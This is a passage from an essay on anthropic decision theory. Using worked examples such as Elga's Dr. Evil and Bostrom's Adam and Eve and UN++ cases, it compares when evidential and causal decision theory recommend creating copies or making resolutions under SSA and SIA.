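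The same difficulty affects practical defences of other theories. In an early paper on his anthropic decision theory, Armstrong (2011) claimed only that agents who follow it can make certain gains, not that it was the ideal theory of rational choice. In his account, what agents should do also depends on whether they are selfish or care about one another, so anyone who defends a theory by its gains has to specify whose gains they mean.

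### Binding oneself before the copying

An agent who follows EDT and knows in the evening that she is the original would bind herself to press "sim", although in the morning she would choose not to press it. Someone could exploit this change of mind by selling her a lock in the evening and the key in the morning. In the money version, "sim" gets the original an extra $1, so in the evening she would pay up to $1 for a lock that forced her to press it. In the morning she expects about $2.01 if the lock stays on and $9 if it comes off, so she would pay up to $6.99 for the key.

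A dealer who charged her 99 cents for the lock and $6.98 for the key would leave her with $1.03. She could have had $9 by refusing both offers and pressing "not sim". No copies exist here, so the original bears the whole loss. If she foresaw the second offer, she wouldn't buy the lock and would keep her $9. A causal decision theorist would get $10 without needing a lock.

Whether the evening and the morning conflict depends on what the copies share with the original.

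| What the copies share | EDT's advice in the evening | EDT's advice in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the evening | Plan to press "sim" | Press "sim" |
| A memory of the evening, but they did not live through it | Bind yourself to "sim" | Press "not sim" |
| The evening itself | Don't bind yourself to "sim" | Press "not sim" |

If the copies have no memory of the evening, an agent who remembers it in the morning can conclude that she is the original. She compares 1 with 0.9 and presses "sim", so she didn't need to bind herself. The conflict arises only if the copies remember the moment of binding but start running after it.

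If the simulations include the evening, the copies also face the choice of whether to bind themselves. An agent facing that choice then can't tell whether she is a copy. She expects 0.201 if she binds herself to "sim" and 0.9 if she binds herself to "not sim", the same as at the buttons. EDT's advice is now consistent, but the original gets 0.9 instead of 1. To get 1, she would have to bind herself before the simulated period begins, which is impossible if the simulation covers her whole life.

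Lukas Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* examines a similar conflict between an agent and the successor she designs. Alice and Bob each deploy a program to play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can deploy a program that never pays, or an evidential program that pays if its payment would be good news according to Alice's prior beliefs. Bob has the same options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either. If both deploy the evidential program, the two programs will almost certainly act alike.

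Alice's evidential program would therefore pay, since it would expect to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice doesn't regard her choice of program as evidence about which program Bob deploys or what his program does, so from her point of view the evidential program would waste a dollar. Under EDT, she should therefore deploy the program that never pays. Finnveden suspects that this generalizes, and that an EDT agent wants her successor to benefit those whose choices were correlated with *hers*, and to ignore any new correlations between its choices and those of others. He assumes that the agents can't observe or predict one another. If Alice and Bob could see which program the other had deployed, Alice would do much better with the evidential one.

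The agent in the evening is in a similar position to Alice. Pressing "sim" in the morning will be evidence that she is a copy, but binding herself to "sim" in the evening is not, so she wants a successor who will ignore that evidence. This extends Finnveden's argument from correlations between different agents' choices to a correlation between an agent's choice and who she is.

Finnveden also argues that an EDT agent would want her successor to keep learning about the correlations she had when she chose that successor. In his example, each of three people can pay $1 to send $3 to another. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's. In each case, choosing to pay raises by 50 percentage points the probability that the other person makes the corresponding choice. Alice does best to send money to Carol, because this is evidence that Bob will send money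 to Alice. She expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Suppose that for 10 cents Alice can check one of these three links, which is equally likely to be perfect or absent. She does best to check Carol's link to her and pay Carol only if it holds. Bob, reasoning similarly, would then pay Alice only if her link to him held, which is exactly when her choice is evidence about his. She would expect to receive $1.50 and to gain $0.90 after costs. If she instead checked her own link to Bob and paid Carol only if it held, Bob would pay her only if his link to Carol held, and she would expect to receive $0.75 and to gain $0.15. So she should look for evidence about who can influence her in this evidential sense.

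In the button case, the equivalent evidence would be that the copies had lived through the evening too. The agent who binds herself would want her morning self to reconsider if she learned this, but not merely because she no longer knew who she was.

### Whether utility can refer to "me"

The agent wants whatever is best for "me". In the evening, "me" means the person who will wake up in her bed, and in the morning it means whichever of the 1,001 agents she is. Perhaps the conflict comes from this desire and not from EDT.

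One commenter under pallas's post argued that a goal containing the word "I" has a "dangling identity-pointer" and changes when somebody copies the agent. Agents have reason to stop their goals drifting over time, and the commenter thought that for the same reason they should replace "I" with a particular individual. This is why D, before entering the copying machine, changed the wish "that I be king" to "that D be king". Another reader objected that D might come out of the machine as D2, the copy, and would then have helped to make somebody else king. The strength of this objection depends on what makes someone the same person over time. D has nothing to fear from the change if D survives only as the person with the original body, but has a good reason not to make it if both people who come out are equally D's continuation.

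The commenter who wanted utility to depend only on the history of the world went further, claiming that physically identical agents can't have different goals. Pallas replied with the example of a copy standing 100 metres from the original. Each cares about the body at its own location, so in that sense their goals differ, even though they will act alike in games such as this one. Another objection was that a utility function is supposed to guide decisions, so it is useless if you can't know, even in principle, what value it gives to the universe you are in. One participant answered that people often act without knowing how much they stand to gain, and that the agent can still calculate an expected payoff for each option, but conceded that this doesn't show the result means anything.

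*Where do selfish values come from?* distinguishes three kinds of selfish values: those that depend on what the agent perceives, those that depend on a fixed description of the world, and those that change. D's revised wish is of the second kind. The agent at the buttons can be understood as having values that change overnight, as "me" comes to refer to a different set of candidates. On that reading, she binds herself in the evening for the ordinary reason that she expects to want something else by morning.

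*Treating anthropic selfish preferences as an extension of TDT* keeps selfish preferences and tries to make them easier to apply. In timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if she were deciding the output of the reasoning that she and her copies share. The author first observes that unselfish preferences cause little trouble. If Sleeping Beauty bets for a charity, she can follow the policy that raises the most money, whatever her credence in heads. The author hoped to make selfish choices almost as simple by defining selfishness in terms of the future people causally descended from the agent.

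That still leaves the question of how to add up the descendants' interests. The author pointed out that if many copies each get a cookie, no law of physics determines whether their common ancestor should value this as one cookie or as many. The author required the ancestor and descendants to agree about what a cookie is worth, and averaged over the copies, but said that this result should not be trusted.

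A commenter gave a counterexample to averaging. You are on a spaceship that an enemy is about to destroy, and you can send copies of yourself to other ships in the fleet. The safest ship has about a 10% chance of surviving, the next a little over 9%, and so on. A single copy on the safest ship has a 10% chance. Adding a copy on the second-safest ship lowers the average but raises the chance that at least one copy survives to about 18%. Copying yourself to every ship makes it very likely that at least one copy survives, but a single copy is still the best choice under averaging.

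The author had conceded that averaging should cover only copies you would like to be, which might exclude those about to die. The commenter therefore specified that every copy spends its first ten minutes warm, contented and dim-witted, and that the battle lasts only five minutes. The doomed copies would never know they were about to die, so it is hard to say why you wouldn't want to be one of them.

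The author also accepted that selfish agents who can modify themselves will adopt unselfish preferences if their current ones conflict with their descendants' and the new ones would not. The agent has this motive in the evening, since she could avoid the conflict by making everyone who wakes up care only about the original. But she can do this only while she knows who the original is. If she first considers it at the buttons, she is already one of the people whose interests are in question, and if she is a copy, she would be giving up caring about herself for someone else's benefit.

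## The conditions under which evidential decision theory recommends creating copies

EDT recommended against pressing "sim" and in favour of the simulated rescue, but one rule covers both cases. Let a be the value of what happens to the original after the choice, and b the value of what happens to a copy. Acting to create copies costs the agent k, whichever agent she is. (A copy who presses the button creates nobody, but she still pays.) Her probability of being a copy is p₁ if she supposes that she presses it and p₀ if she supposes that she doesn't. For an agent with self-regarding values, Jeffrey's rule gives

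V(create) = p₁b + (1 − p₁)a − k

V(don't create) = p₀b + (1 − p₀)a

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that EDT recommends creating copies if

(p₁ − p₀)(b − a) > k

The left side is the amount by which the act raises her probability of being a copy, multiplied by how much better it is to be one. In the causal calculation, her probability of being a copy is the same for both acts, so everything cancels except k, her loss from the act. CDT therefore recommends creating copies only if k is negative, meaning that she gains from the act whether or not she is a copy.

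Suppose creating 99 copies directly lowers the agent's utility by 1, and the life ahead is worth 10 to a copy and 0 to the original. Let p₁ be 0.99 and p₀ be 0.01, which allows for a small chance that she is a copy who refuses. Creating the copies then has a net value of 0.98 × 10 − 1 = 8.8 under EDT and −1 under CDT. In the button game, k was −0.1 because pressing "sim" gave a bonus of 0.1. But copies fared worse by 0.8, so the left side was about −0.8, which is less than k, and EDT recommended against pressing "sim".

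For EDT to recommend paying for copies, several things have to be true:

- At the moment of choice, the agent cannot tell whether she is the original or a copy.
- Copies fare better than the original afterwards.
- She cares about whichever agent she turns out to be.
- Copies are likely enough to choose as the original does.
- Her knowledge of her own inclinations has not already given her the evidence that the act would provide.
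- She gives enough credence to being a copy, if copies exist.

### Sharing the moment of choice

If the agent knows that she is the original, p₁ and p₀ are both zero, so nothing offsets the cost of creating copies. Suppose a company offers to scan her brain tomorrow and start 99 copies from the scan, all of whom will remember signing the contract. However pleasant their lives, they will only remember signing, so the fact that she is signing now is no evidence that she is one of them. The simulations can run later, as long as the copies live through the moment of choice. In the variant of *Simulation argument meets decision theory* in which the simulations begin a year later, the copies still experience that moment, so the agent's choice can be evidence about whether she is a copy.

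An original can also stop knowing who she is after she makes the copies. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same subjective state as him and set to be tortured if it surrendered. When he read the message from the Philosophy Defense Force, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and would not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga calls this a "brain race" and is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on it.

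A referee objected that Dr. Evil would remember installing the brains and so would know that he wasn't one of them. Elga replies that Dr. Evil should trust the memory as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but not as proof that he is Dr. Evil, since every brain has the same memory. He knows who he is during the installation, so the later doubt gives him no evidential reason to install the brains. His reason at that point is causal, because the brains will change what he later believes and therefore what he does. A causal decision theorist could install them for the same purpose.

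The copies must also be agents that she could be. *Naturalized induction*, a LessWrong post about how an agent finds itself in a description of the physical world, shows that this condition can change which action is best. In its example, there are two possible worlds, each with one agent who has a button. Pressing the button adds 1 unit of value in the first world and subtracts 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. If the agent in the second world might also be you, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing has an expected value of −24.5. But if that agent couldn't be you, you can infer from your own existence that the second world isn't actual, so you can safely press.

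The post expresses doubt that there is any objective fact about whether a physical process is running a given algorithm. If there is no such fact, p₁ depends partly on a decision about what to count as a copy. An agent who accepts that there is a fact, but is unsure whether simulations have experiences, can include that uncertainty in her calculation. If she reasons by SSA and is certain that copies would choose as she does, she should create the 99 copies as long as her credence that they would have experiences is at least a little over 10%.

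### How the copies fare

If copies have the same future as the original, b − a is zero and EDT gives her no reason to create them. Their lives must match hers up to the choice, because otherwise she could tell whether she was the original or a copy. Any advantage to being a copy must therefore come after the choice.

The value b is an average over all the copies she might be. Suppose she can provide the good life for only ten of the 99, and the other 89 get 0. Then b is about 1.01, and creating them all has a net value of about −0.01. She would do better to create only those ten. She would still be about 91% likely to be a copy, and the net value would be about 8.

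The rule depends only on the difference between b and a. If the original's future is worth −20 and a copy's is worth −10, the net value is again 8.8. A self-regarding evidential decision theorist would then pay to bring 99 miserable people into existence because they would be less miserable than the original. This result is not due to EDT alone, since the agent also doesn't care about anybody else, but it shows that the recommendation has little to do with making the world better.

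### Whose fate counts, and who counts as the same person

Other values lead to different recommendations. For simplicity, suppose that the copies always choose as the original does, so p₀ is zero, and that the lives are again worth 10 and 0.

| What the agent cares about | Net value of creating under EDT | CDT's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Her own fate | 8.9 | Don't create |
| The average fate | 8.9 | Create |
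| The total | 890 | Create |
| The original's fate | −1 | Don't create |

CDT recommends creating copies to an agent who cares about the average or the total, even if she is 99% sure that she is a copy. If she is a copy, pressing lowers the total by 1 and the average by 0.01. If she is the original, pressing raises the total by 890 and the average by 8.9, so a 1% chance of being the original is enough to justify it. The two theories disagree only about the self-regarding agent, although EDT gives the same figure for her as for an agent who cares about the average.

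Concern for the total differs from the other three because it depends on whether a life is worth having at all. In the case with the miserable copies, creating them would change the total from −20 to −1,010 before costs, so an agent who cares about the total would refuse. An agent who cares about the average would create them, since the average would rise from −20 to −10.1.

For an agent with self-regarding values, the recommendation also depends on which future people count as her, and theories of personal identity differ on this. In the case of the company that makes copies from tomorrow's scan, she loses 1 by signing and gains nothing if she survives only as the person with her present body. But if psychological continuity makes each copy as much her continuation as the original is, and she gives all 100 futures equal weight, signing is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 to her. CDT also recommends signing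 in that case, because her signature causes those futures to exist, and her reason to create copies doesn't depend on any doubt about who she is.

By contrast, an agent at the button who wonders who she is *now* doesn't need a theory of identity over time. *Against Self-Location* draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of "time-slice rationality", on which you can work out what someone ought to believe without settling what makes her the same person over time. Believers in bodily continuity and believers in psychological continuity should then agree about p₁, but they may disagree about a and b. On a very generous psychological view, even the original shares in the copies' good futures, because the copies remember this moment as part of their own lives. The original's prospects are then as good as a copy's, and the case for creating copies becomes causal again.

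### How closely the choices must match

A deterministic program started twice from the same state gives the same result both times, unless the hardware fails, but copies made from an imperfect record might sometimes choose differently from the original. To see what difference that makes, suppose that the original is equally likely to press the button or refuse, that pressing it creates 99 copies, and that each copy then presses with probability m.

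Under SSA, with only the agents in the game in the reference class, the history in which the original pressed gets credence 1/2, which the agent divides equally among 100 people. The history in which the original refused also gets 1/2, but there is only one person in it. So the agent has four possibilities to consider:

| Who she might be | Credence under SSA |
|---|---|
| The original, pressing | 0.005 |
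| A copy, pressing | 0.495 × m |
| A copy, refusing | 0.495 × (1 − m) |
| The original, refusing | 0.5 |

She finds p₁ by dividing her credence that she is a copy who presses by her total credence that she presses. She finds p₀ the same way, using the two possibilities in which she refuses.

| Chance that a copy presses, if the original did | p₁ under SSA | p₀ under SSA | p₁ − p₀ under SSA | p₁ − p₀ under SIA |
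|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0 |

(The figures of 0.99 and 0.01 in the first example correspond to copies who match the original 99% of the time.)

In the last row, each copy's choice is as random as a coin toss, yet under SSA pressing is still strong evidence of being a copy, because the original's act determines whether there are any copies. Someone who refuses may be the only person in her history, but someone who presses cannot be, because if she is the original she has just created 99 copies. Refusing is therefore evidence of being alone, and so of being the original, even if nobody's choice resembles anybody else's. With a cost of 1 and an advantage of 10, EDT recommends creating copies under SSA as long as each copy has more than about a 1.5% chance of pressing.

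Under SIA, your choice is no longer evidence about whether you are the original or a copy. Suppose the game is run 200 times. The original presses in 100 runs, creating 9,900 copies in total, and half of those copies press too. So 100 originals and 4,950 copies press, and the same numbers refuse. Copies make up 98% of each group, and SIA assigns credence by headcount, so you are equally likely to be a copy whether you press or refuse. SSA first divides credence equally between runs in which the original presses and runs in which it refuses, so the 100 originals who refused get half of all the credence, although they are only about 1% of the people.

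The choice between SSA and SIA made no difference when the copies matched the original perfectly, but it reverses the recommendation when they match 90% of the time. Creating copies then has a net value of about 8 under SSA and −0.2 under SIA. Under SIA, the copies must match at least about 92% of the time to be worth creating. The claim that EDT recommends creating copies even without any correlation between choices is therefore only as credible as SSA. SSA implies that creating 99 strangers who decide by tossing coins could be good news about yourself. This is hard to accept, and a defender of SIA can fairly count it against SSA.

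Matching choices are not enough by themselves. *Naturalized induction* mentions two algorithms for sorting a list, merge sort and insertion sort, which always produce the same output through different steps. Similarly, a program could predict the agent's choice without error and have none of her experiences. Running that program 99 times would not raise p₁, because she could not be any of those 99 runs.

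### Whether knowing your inclination removes the evidence

Some evidential decision theorists deny that EDT and CDT disagree as often as they seem to. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence of the gene, and EDT appears to recommend against it. But if the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them the desire, someone who notices the desire in herself already has that evidence. Smoking gives her no further evidence of the gene, so EDT permits it. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence", after the felt urge to smoke.

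Ellery Eells extended the defence from felt urges to an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Eells held in 1985 that EDT gives the right advice to anyone who properly monitors her own deliberation. Critics objected that people don't fully know what they believe and want. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger answers that an agent can gain the knowledge she needs while deliberating, and defends a modest version of the idea for Newcomb's problem.

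The Prisoner's Dilemma with twins is the closest case to copying in this literature. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* explains how Eells's argument applies to it. Each twin knows his own beliefs and desires, which are already evidence of what the other is likely to do. Given that evidence, his own choice provides no more, so EDT recommends confessing, as CDT does. The paper adds that this argument ignores slips between choosing and acting. If the twins' slips also matched, a twin's own action could give him further evidence about what the other does.

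Suppose the agent at the button notices an inclination that makes her 90% likely to press. She can infer that the original probably pressed and that copies probably exist. Any copies have the same inclination, so she can't tell directly from it whether she is one of them.

If we grant Eells that, given this inclination, each agent's choice is independent of the others', then under SIA her probability of being a copy is 98.9% whether she presses or refuses, and the tickle defence succeeds. Under SSA it is 98.9% if she presses and 47% if she refuses, so creating copies still has a net value of about 4.2. No such difference remains in the smoker's case, because smoking and the disease have a common cause that the smoker can learn about by introspection. But if the agent here is the original, pressing the button creates the copies, and knowing what led to an act doesn't remove its connection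 with its effects.

The assumption of independence fails when the copies are exact. An exact copy goes through the original's whole deliberation, including any introspection, and reaches the same result. An agent who is 90% inclined to press may still refuse, but if she does, the original refused too, so there are no copies and p₀ is zero. The difference between p₁ and p₀ therefore stays at 0.99 under either rule, however well she can predict her own choice, until she is certain of it and one of the two probabilities is undefined. The tickle defence works when agents with the same inclination can still choose differently, which exact copies cannot do.

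### Objections to equal credence

All these calculations take p₁ from the indifference principle. In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) confirmed with a Bayesian calculation that Elga's argument for the principle is circular, because the step in which Al stays 10% confident of heads already assumes equal credence. They found no inconsistency in starting from unequal credences. Elga told them in an email that he could accept that step as a premise without defending it, because he found it credible independently of the principle. They agreed that this would avoid the circularity but did not share his confidence in the premise. They still regard equal credence as a reasonable default and think Dr. Evil should surrender.

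Losing the proof only slightly weakens the case for creating copies. With perfect matching, p₁ only needs to exceed k/(b − a), which is 0.1 in the example. EDT would therefore recommend that the agent keep her money only if she were at least 90% sure that she was the original, despite knowing of 99 others with exactly her experience.

Weatherson also rejects the default, and argues that Al's credence in heads need not stay at 10%. In one example, Mack bets on a six-horse race by rolling a fair die and backing the horse with that number. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns, for instance, that the die fell on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Before, she had good reason to give each face of the die one chance in six, but now her view of the die is as vague as her view of the horses. Weatherson thinks Al's view of the coin becomes vague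 in the same way, because he has learned that it fell heads if and only if he is Al.

On this view, the agent's credence should be a range. Weatherson suggests that even if she treats two candidates alike, her credence in being each one could range from 0.4 to 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8, or from 0 to 1. Suppose the button would create a single copy, at the same cost and with the same payoffs. If her credence that she is the copy ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, creating it has a net value between 1 and 7, so EDT still recommends creating it despite the objection. If her credence ranges from 0 to 1, the net value is between −1 and 9, and EDT gives no recommendation.

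Another argument in Weatherson's paper concerns infinitely many immortal duplicates. Each has a hidden serial number on her left leg and, on her right, a hidden count of how many times her memory has been wiped. Given any particular value of either number, indifference makes it certain that the other is higher. This is good evidence against a general principle of indifference, though Weatherson does not regard it as a refutation. An agent considering exactly 99 copies doesn't face the problem.

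The other argument relies on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that your evidence depends on what you know, so two people with identical experiences can have different evidence. An original who knows that she has hands would then have evidence that she isn't a simulation, and EDT would tell her not to pay for copies. But a copy would be just as confident of having hands, so the original could hardly use this evidence to reassure herself. Weatherson admits that assuming Williamson's view would beg the question against Elga.

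*Against Self-Location* goes further and argues that reason requires only that such credences be probabilistically consistent. When we treat the faces of a die as equally likely, we rely on the symmetry of the physical process that selects one of them, and we can test our assumption by rolling the die. But no process places "you" in either the original or a copy, so beyond the existence of the original and the copies, there is no physical fact for a probability to reflect. The paper adds that counting people is only one way to divide the possibilities. One could divide them by body mass instead, and give a heavier copy more credence.

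It proposes that these credences express how much you care about each candidate. Suppose researchers make five copies of you, randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed them for a year in proportion to their numbers while they sleep. On waking, each copy bets on her number before she can find out how heavy she is. If you want the copies to win as many bets as possible, they should all bet on 1, because two of them have that number. If you care about their winnings in proportion to their mass, they should all bet on 10. Neither policy is irrational, but the credences you appear to have about who you are depend on which one you follow.

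The philosopher David Builes has defended equal credence by arguing that any other credence would make you disagree with your copies. If you are confident that you are the original, all your copies are just as confident that they are, and they are wrong. The paper replies that disagreement is a sign of error only if there is a uniquely rational credence, which is the question in dispute. That may be right, but someone who uses her credence to predict what will happen to her has a reason to care that 99 people in her position would be mistaken.

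If credences only express care, the agent is free to care less about copies than about the original. The paper gives a practical reason for ignoring Boltzmann brains, which form by chance fluctuations of matter. Most of them would vanish before they could enjoy any winnings. That reason doesn't apply to copies with good lives ahead of them. In the example with 99 copies and perfect matching, EDT recommends creating them unless the agent gives each copy less than about 1/891 of the weight she gives the original.

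On this reading, however, her 99% reflects equal concern for 100 people rather than what she expects, and the value of 8.9 that she assigns to creating copies is the average benefit to those people. She would then not be managing the news, and a causal decision theorist who shared her concern for the average would also create the copies. But she would no longer care only about herself.

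## Promising to create observers depending on a chance event

In the copying cases, an agent's act could be evidence about who she was only if she was unsure whether she was the original. But an agent who reasons by SSA can, even if she knows who she is, have an evidential reason to promise to create people if a chance event has an outcome she doesn't want. The new people need not resemble her, and they may know that they are not her.

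### Adam and the deer

The standard cases come from Bostrom's (2001) *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. Adam and Eve are the only people who have ever lived, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve resolve to have a child, by a method that cannot fail, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of such a deer appearing is one in ten thousand. Yet if Adam reasons by SSA, he can skip the hunt, almost certain that the deer will come.

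If no deer comes, Adam and Eve will be the first two of billions of people, which is a very unlikely position for a random member of that population. If a deer comes, they will be the only people who ever live, so Adam's position is unsurprising. Since he knows he is one of the first two, he should think a deer is more likely to come.

The calculation is simplest for an agent who starts alone. Let p be the prior chance of the good event, and let N be the number of extra observers she will create if it fails. If the event happens, she is the only observer in her reference class, so the probability that a random member is the first is 1. If it fails, there are N + 1 observers and the probability is 1/(N + 1). By Bayes' theorem, her credence in the event should be

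p / (p + (1 − p)/(N + 1))

The resolution therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the event by N + 1.

In a more recent thought experiment, "Save the puppy", you wake up as the only person in existence and see a boulder rolling towards a puppy that you cannot reach. Next to you is a button that would create a trillion people. You firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. If the chance of a swerve is 0.001, your credence should be

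0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/1,000,000,000,001) ≈ 0.999999999

The odds were 999 to 1 against a swerve and are now about a billion to one in favour. Adam and Eve start as two people, so with N descendants their odds rise by a factor of (N + 2)/2. Adam should be about 99.999% confident of getting his deer if two billion descendants depend on it.

The event may even be in the past. In another of Bostrom's cases, Adam has already shuffled a pack of cards when he and Eve resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. They can then be almost certain that the queen is on top.

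SIA doesn't have these consequences. Exactly one person has the evidence of someone standing alone in front of the boulder whether or not it swerves, so the probability of a swerve stays at 0.001.

Bostrom motivates the SSA calculation with a case that looks more innocent. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine also creates one person in each of cells 2 to 100. You wake in a cell, knowing all this but not your cell number. It seems reasonable to be 50% confident of heads, and to think you have a 1% chance of being in cell 1 if the coin landed heads. Then you step out and see that you were in cell 1. By Bayes' theorem, you should now be 100/101 confident of tails, which is what the formula gives when p is one half and N is 99. Anyone who accepts the first two figures has to accept the third. An SIA reasoner rejects the first figure,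 and instead starts out 100/101 confident of heads and drops to 50% after seeing the cell number.

### Who has to be in the reference class

The result depends on the agent including the later people in her reference class. If she leaves them out, the class has one member no matter how the boulder rolls, and her credence stays at 0.001.

The effect also depends on who else is in the class. If 100 billion people have already lived and you count them all, pressing the button would raise the total by a factor of only 11, to 1.1 trillion, so your resolution raises the probability of a swerve from 0.1% to about 1.1%. This is why the dramatic cases feature the first people in the world.

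In one case, though, Bostrom gets a large effect in a world with a long history. In the year 2100, an all-powerful and extremely stable world government, UN++, learns that human settlements are threatened by a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves to respond to each burst by building enough space colonies to multiply the total number of people who will ever have lived by a factor m. If there are ten possible bursts, all independent, and m is 1,000, the chance of escaping all ten is ordinarily one in ten billion. Under SSA, the chance of escaping each one becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,000), or about 99.1%, and the chance of escaping all ten is about 91%. If all ten happened, however, the government would have to multiply the total number of people by 10³⁰.

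A defender of SSA might try to block these results by choosing a narrower reference class. If Adam's class contains only people who know that they are among the first two, it excludes his descendants, and the deer is no more likely to appear than usual. But the same kind of restriction also blocks inferences that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates a million people either way. After heads it gives them all red jackets, and after tails it gives one person a red jacket and everyone else a blue one. If you see that your jacket is red, you should surely be very confident that the coin landed heads. But if your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, you are a typical member of it after either result, so your credence in heads stays at 50%.

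In 2001, Bostrom thought it was an open question whether a restricted version of SSA could avoid the strange results and keep the legitimate ones. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a later version of the material, he announces a more general theory that makes the strange results avoidable by letting the reference class vary. A theory with that much freedom can fit many verdicts, but choosing the class to get the right answer about the deer doesn't explain why that answer is right.

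Armstrong finds that changing whom an agent cares about changes her bets just as changing the reference class changes an SSA reasoner's credences. In his betting version of Sleeping Beauty, a coupon pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and Beauty can buy one each time she wakes. If she cares about the average welfare of her awakenings, treated as separate people, she should pay up to 50p. Including one outsider in the average raises the limit to about 57p, and including ten raises it to about 65p. As the number of outsiders grows, the limit approaches 67p, the price an SIA reasoner would seem to favour.

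The analogy suggests a less magical reason to press the puppy button. Suppose an agent cares about average welfare, and losing the puppy would lower her own welfare by 100 units. The average would fall by 100 if she were alone, but by only about a ten-billionth of a unit if she shared the world with a trillion people whose lives were otherwise like hers. Pressing the button therefore reduces the effect of her loss on the average without making the boulder more likely to swerve. A causal decision theorist with these values would press it too.

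### Expecting the event and having a reason to promise

SSA is a rule about belief, so it doesn't by itself tell anyone to make a resolution. Suppose that the puppy's survival is worth 100 to a solitary agent, that its death is worth 0, and that pressing the button would cost her 10. Using SSA for the probabilities, Jeffrey's rule gives

V(resolve) ≈ 0.999999999 × 100 ≈ 100

V(don't resolve) = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

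EDT recommends the resolution. For the causal calculation, let q be her credence that the boulder will swerve. Her resolution doesn't affect the boulder, so q is the same on both lines:

EU(resolve) = 100q − 10(1 − q)

EU(don't resolve) = 100q

CDT recommends against resolving to press the button unless the agent is already certain that the boulder will swerve. A causal decision theorist who has still resolved to press it, perhaps to win a bet, will be as confident as an evidential decision theorist that the boulder will swerve, but she will think it was going to swerve anyway.

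SSA also gives her an odd credence before she decides. Suppose an outsider would think her 50% likely to make the resolution, and nobody else will ever exist if she doesn't. Since making it would probably lead to a trillion later people, her being the first person is evidence that she won't. By SSA, her credence that she will make it should be about 0.1%, and q should be about 0.002. An evidential decision theorist would therefore be almost certain, while deliberating, that she won't do what she has far more reason to do. Bostrom argues similarly that if we accept SSA, we should think it astronomically unlikely that a government like UN++ will ever carry out the plan, because if it did, either a series of strange coincidences would follow or we would turn out to be among the very first of an enormous number of people.

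The resolution must also be one that she will keep. Once the puppy is dead, pressing the button costs her 10 and achieves nothing, so under either theory she would want to break her promise. Let f be the probability that she would keep it. Her credence in a swerve, given the resolution, is then

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − f + f/(N + 1)))

| Probability of keeping the promise | Credence in a swerve |
|---|---|
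| 1 | 0.999999999 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.001 |

Promising more people hardly helps, because the possibility that she breaks her word quickly dominates. At 90% reliability, however, the swerve is still ten times as likely as before, and EDT still recommends the resolution, at a value of about 1 against 0.1. She also needn't worry much about the downside of pressing, because if the boulder does hit the puppy, SSA makes her nearly certain that she will back out. Otherwise there would be a trillion later people.

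These figures bear on Milan Ćirković's suggestion, which Bostrom cites, that the paradoxes might be somewhat less troubling if we doubt that anyone could know such a set-up to be real. Bostrom suspected that realistic numbers would only make the weirdness harder to see.

### Whether Adam has any power

Adam should expect a deer every morning that he makes the resolution and none on the mornings that he doesn't. He might well conclude that his resolutions make the deer appear. For this to hold over ten mornings, the couple would have to intend about 10⁴⁰ descendants, because ten deer in ten mornings have a prior probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

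Bostrom argues that Adam has no such power and that accepting SSA does not commit *us* to thinking he has. Suppose there is an outsider who isn't in the reference class and who shares all of Adam's knowledge except Adam's knowledge of which person he is. For the outsider, the chance that a deer follows the resolution is still one in ten thousand. The outsider and Adam both reason correctly from what they know, but at least one of them will be wrong.

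To find out which, Bostrom supposes that such a couple existed and never tried the trick, and asks what would have happened if they had. He uses a simplified version of David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. You look for the possible world where Adam makes the resolution but that is otherwise most like the actual world in its laws of nature and its history up to that moment. In that world the deer are where they actually were, and no law connects them with Adam's intentions, so almost certainly no deer would have come.

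Adam can follow this argument but cannot use it, because it relies on our knowledge that billions of people were born after him. If he knew that we would exist, he would expect no deer instead of expecting one, because given his resolution, we exist only if no deer comes and he has a child. Without that knowledge, he has no reason to adopt our probabilities. Like a falling barometer before rain, his resolution is evidence to him that a deer will come, but it doesn't cause the deer to come.

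UN++ makes the question more pressing, because people might one day be able to set up such a government. SSA seems to give us good reason to think that if we carried out the plan, we would have prevented the bursts, and we also have some reason to think that we could carry it out. Bostrom denies that we therefore have the power to prevent the bursts. If we don't carry out the plan, it is false that carrying it out would have prevented them. A high conditional probability is not the same as a counterfactual, and this one is high only because we count our own place in history as part of the evidence.

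This argument shows that SSA doesn't give Adam any power. But it doesn't help Adam, because he lacks the premise he would need to correct himself. It also doesn't affect the evidential case for the resolution, because EDT requires only a correlation between the act and the outcome in the agent's own probabilities, not a power. Bostrom accepts that if the bursts would be bad enough, non-causal decision theories recommend that UN++ adopt the plan.

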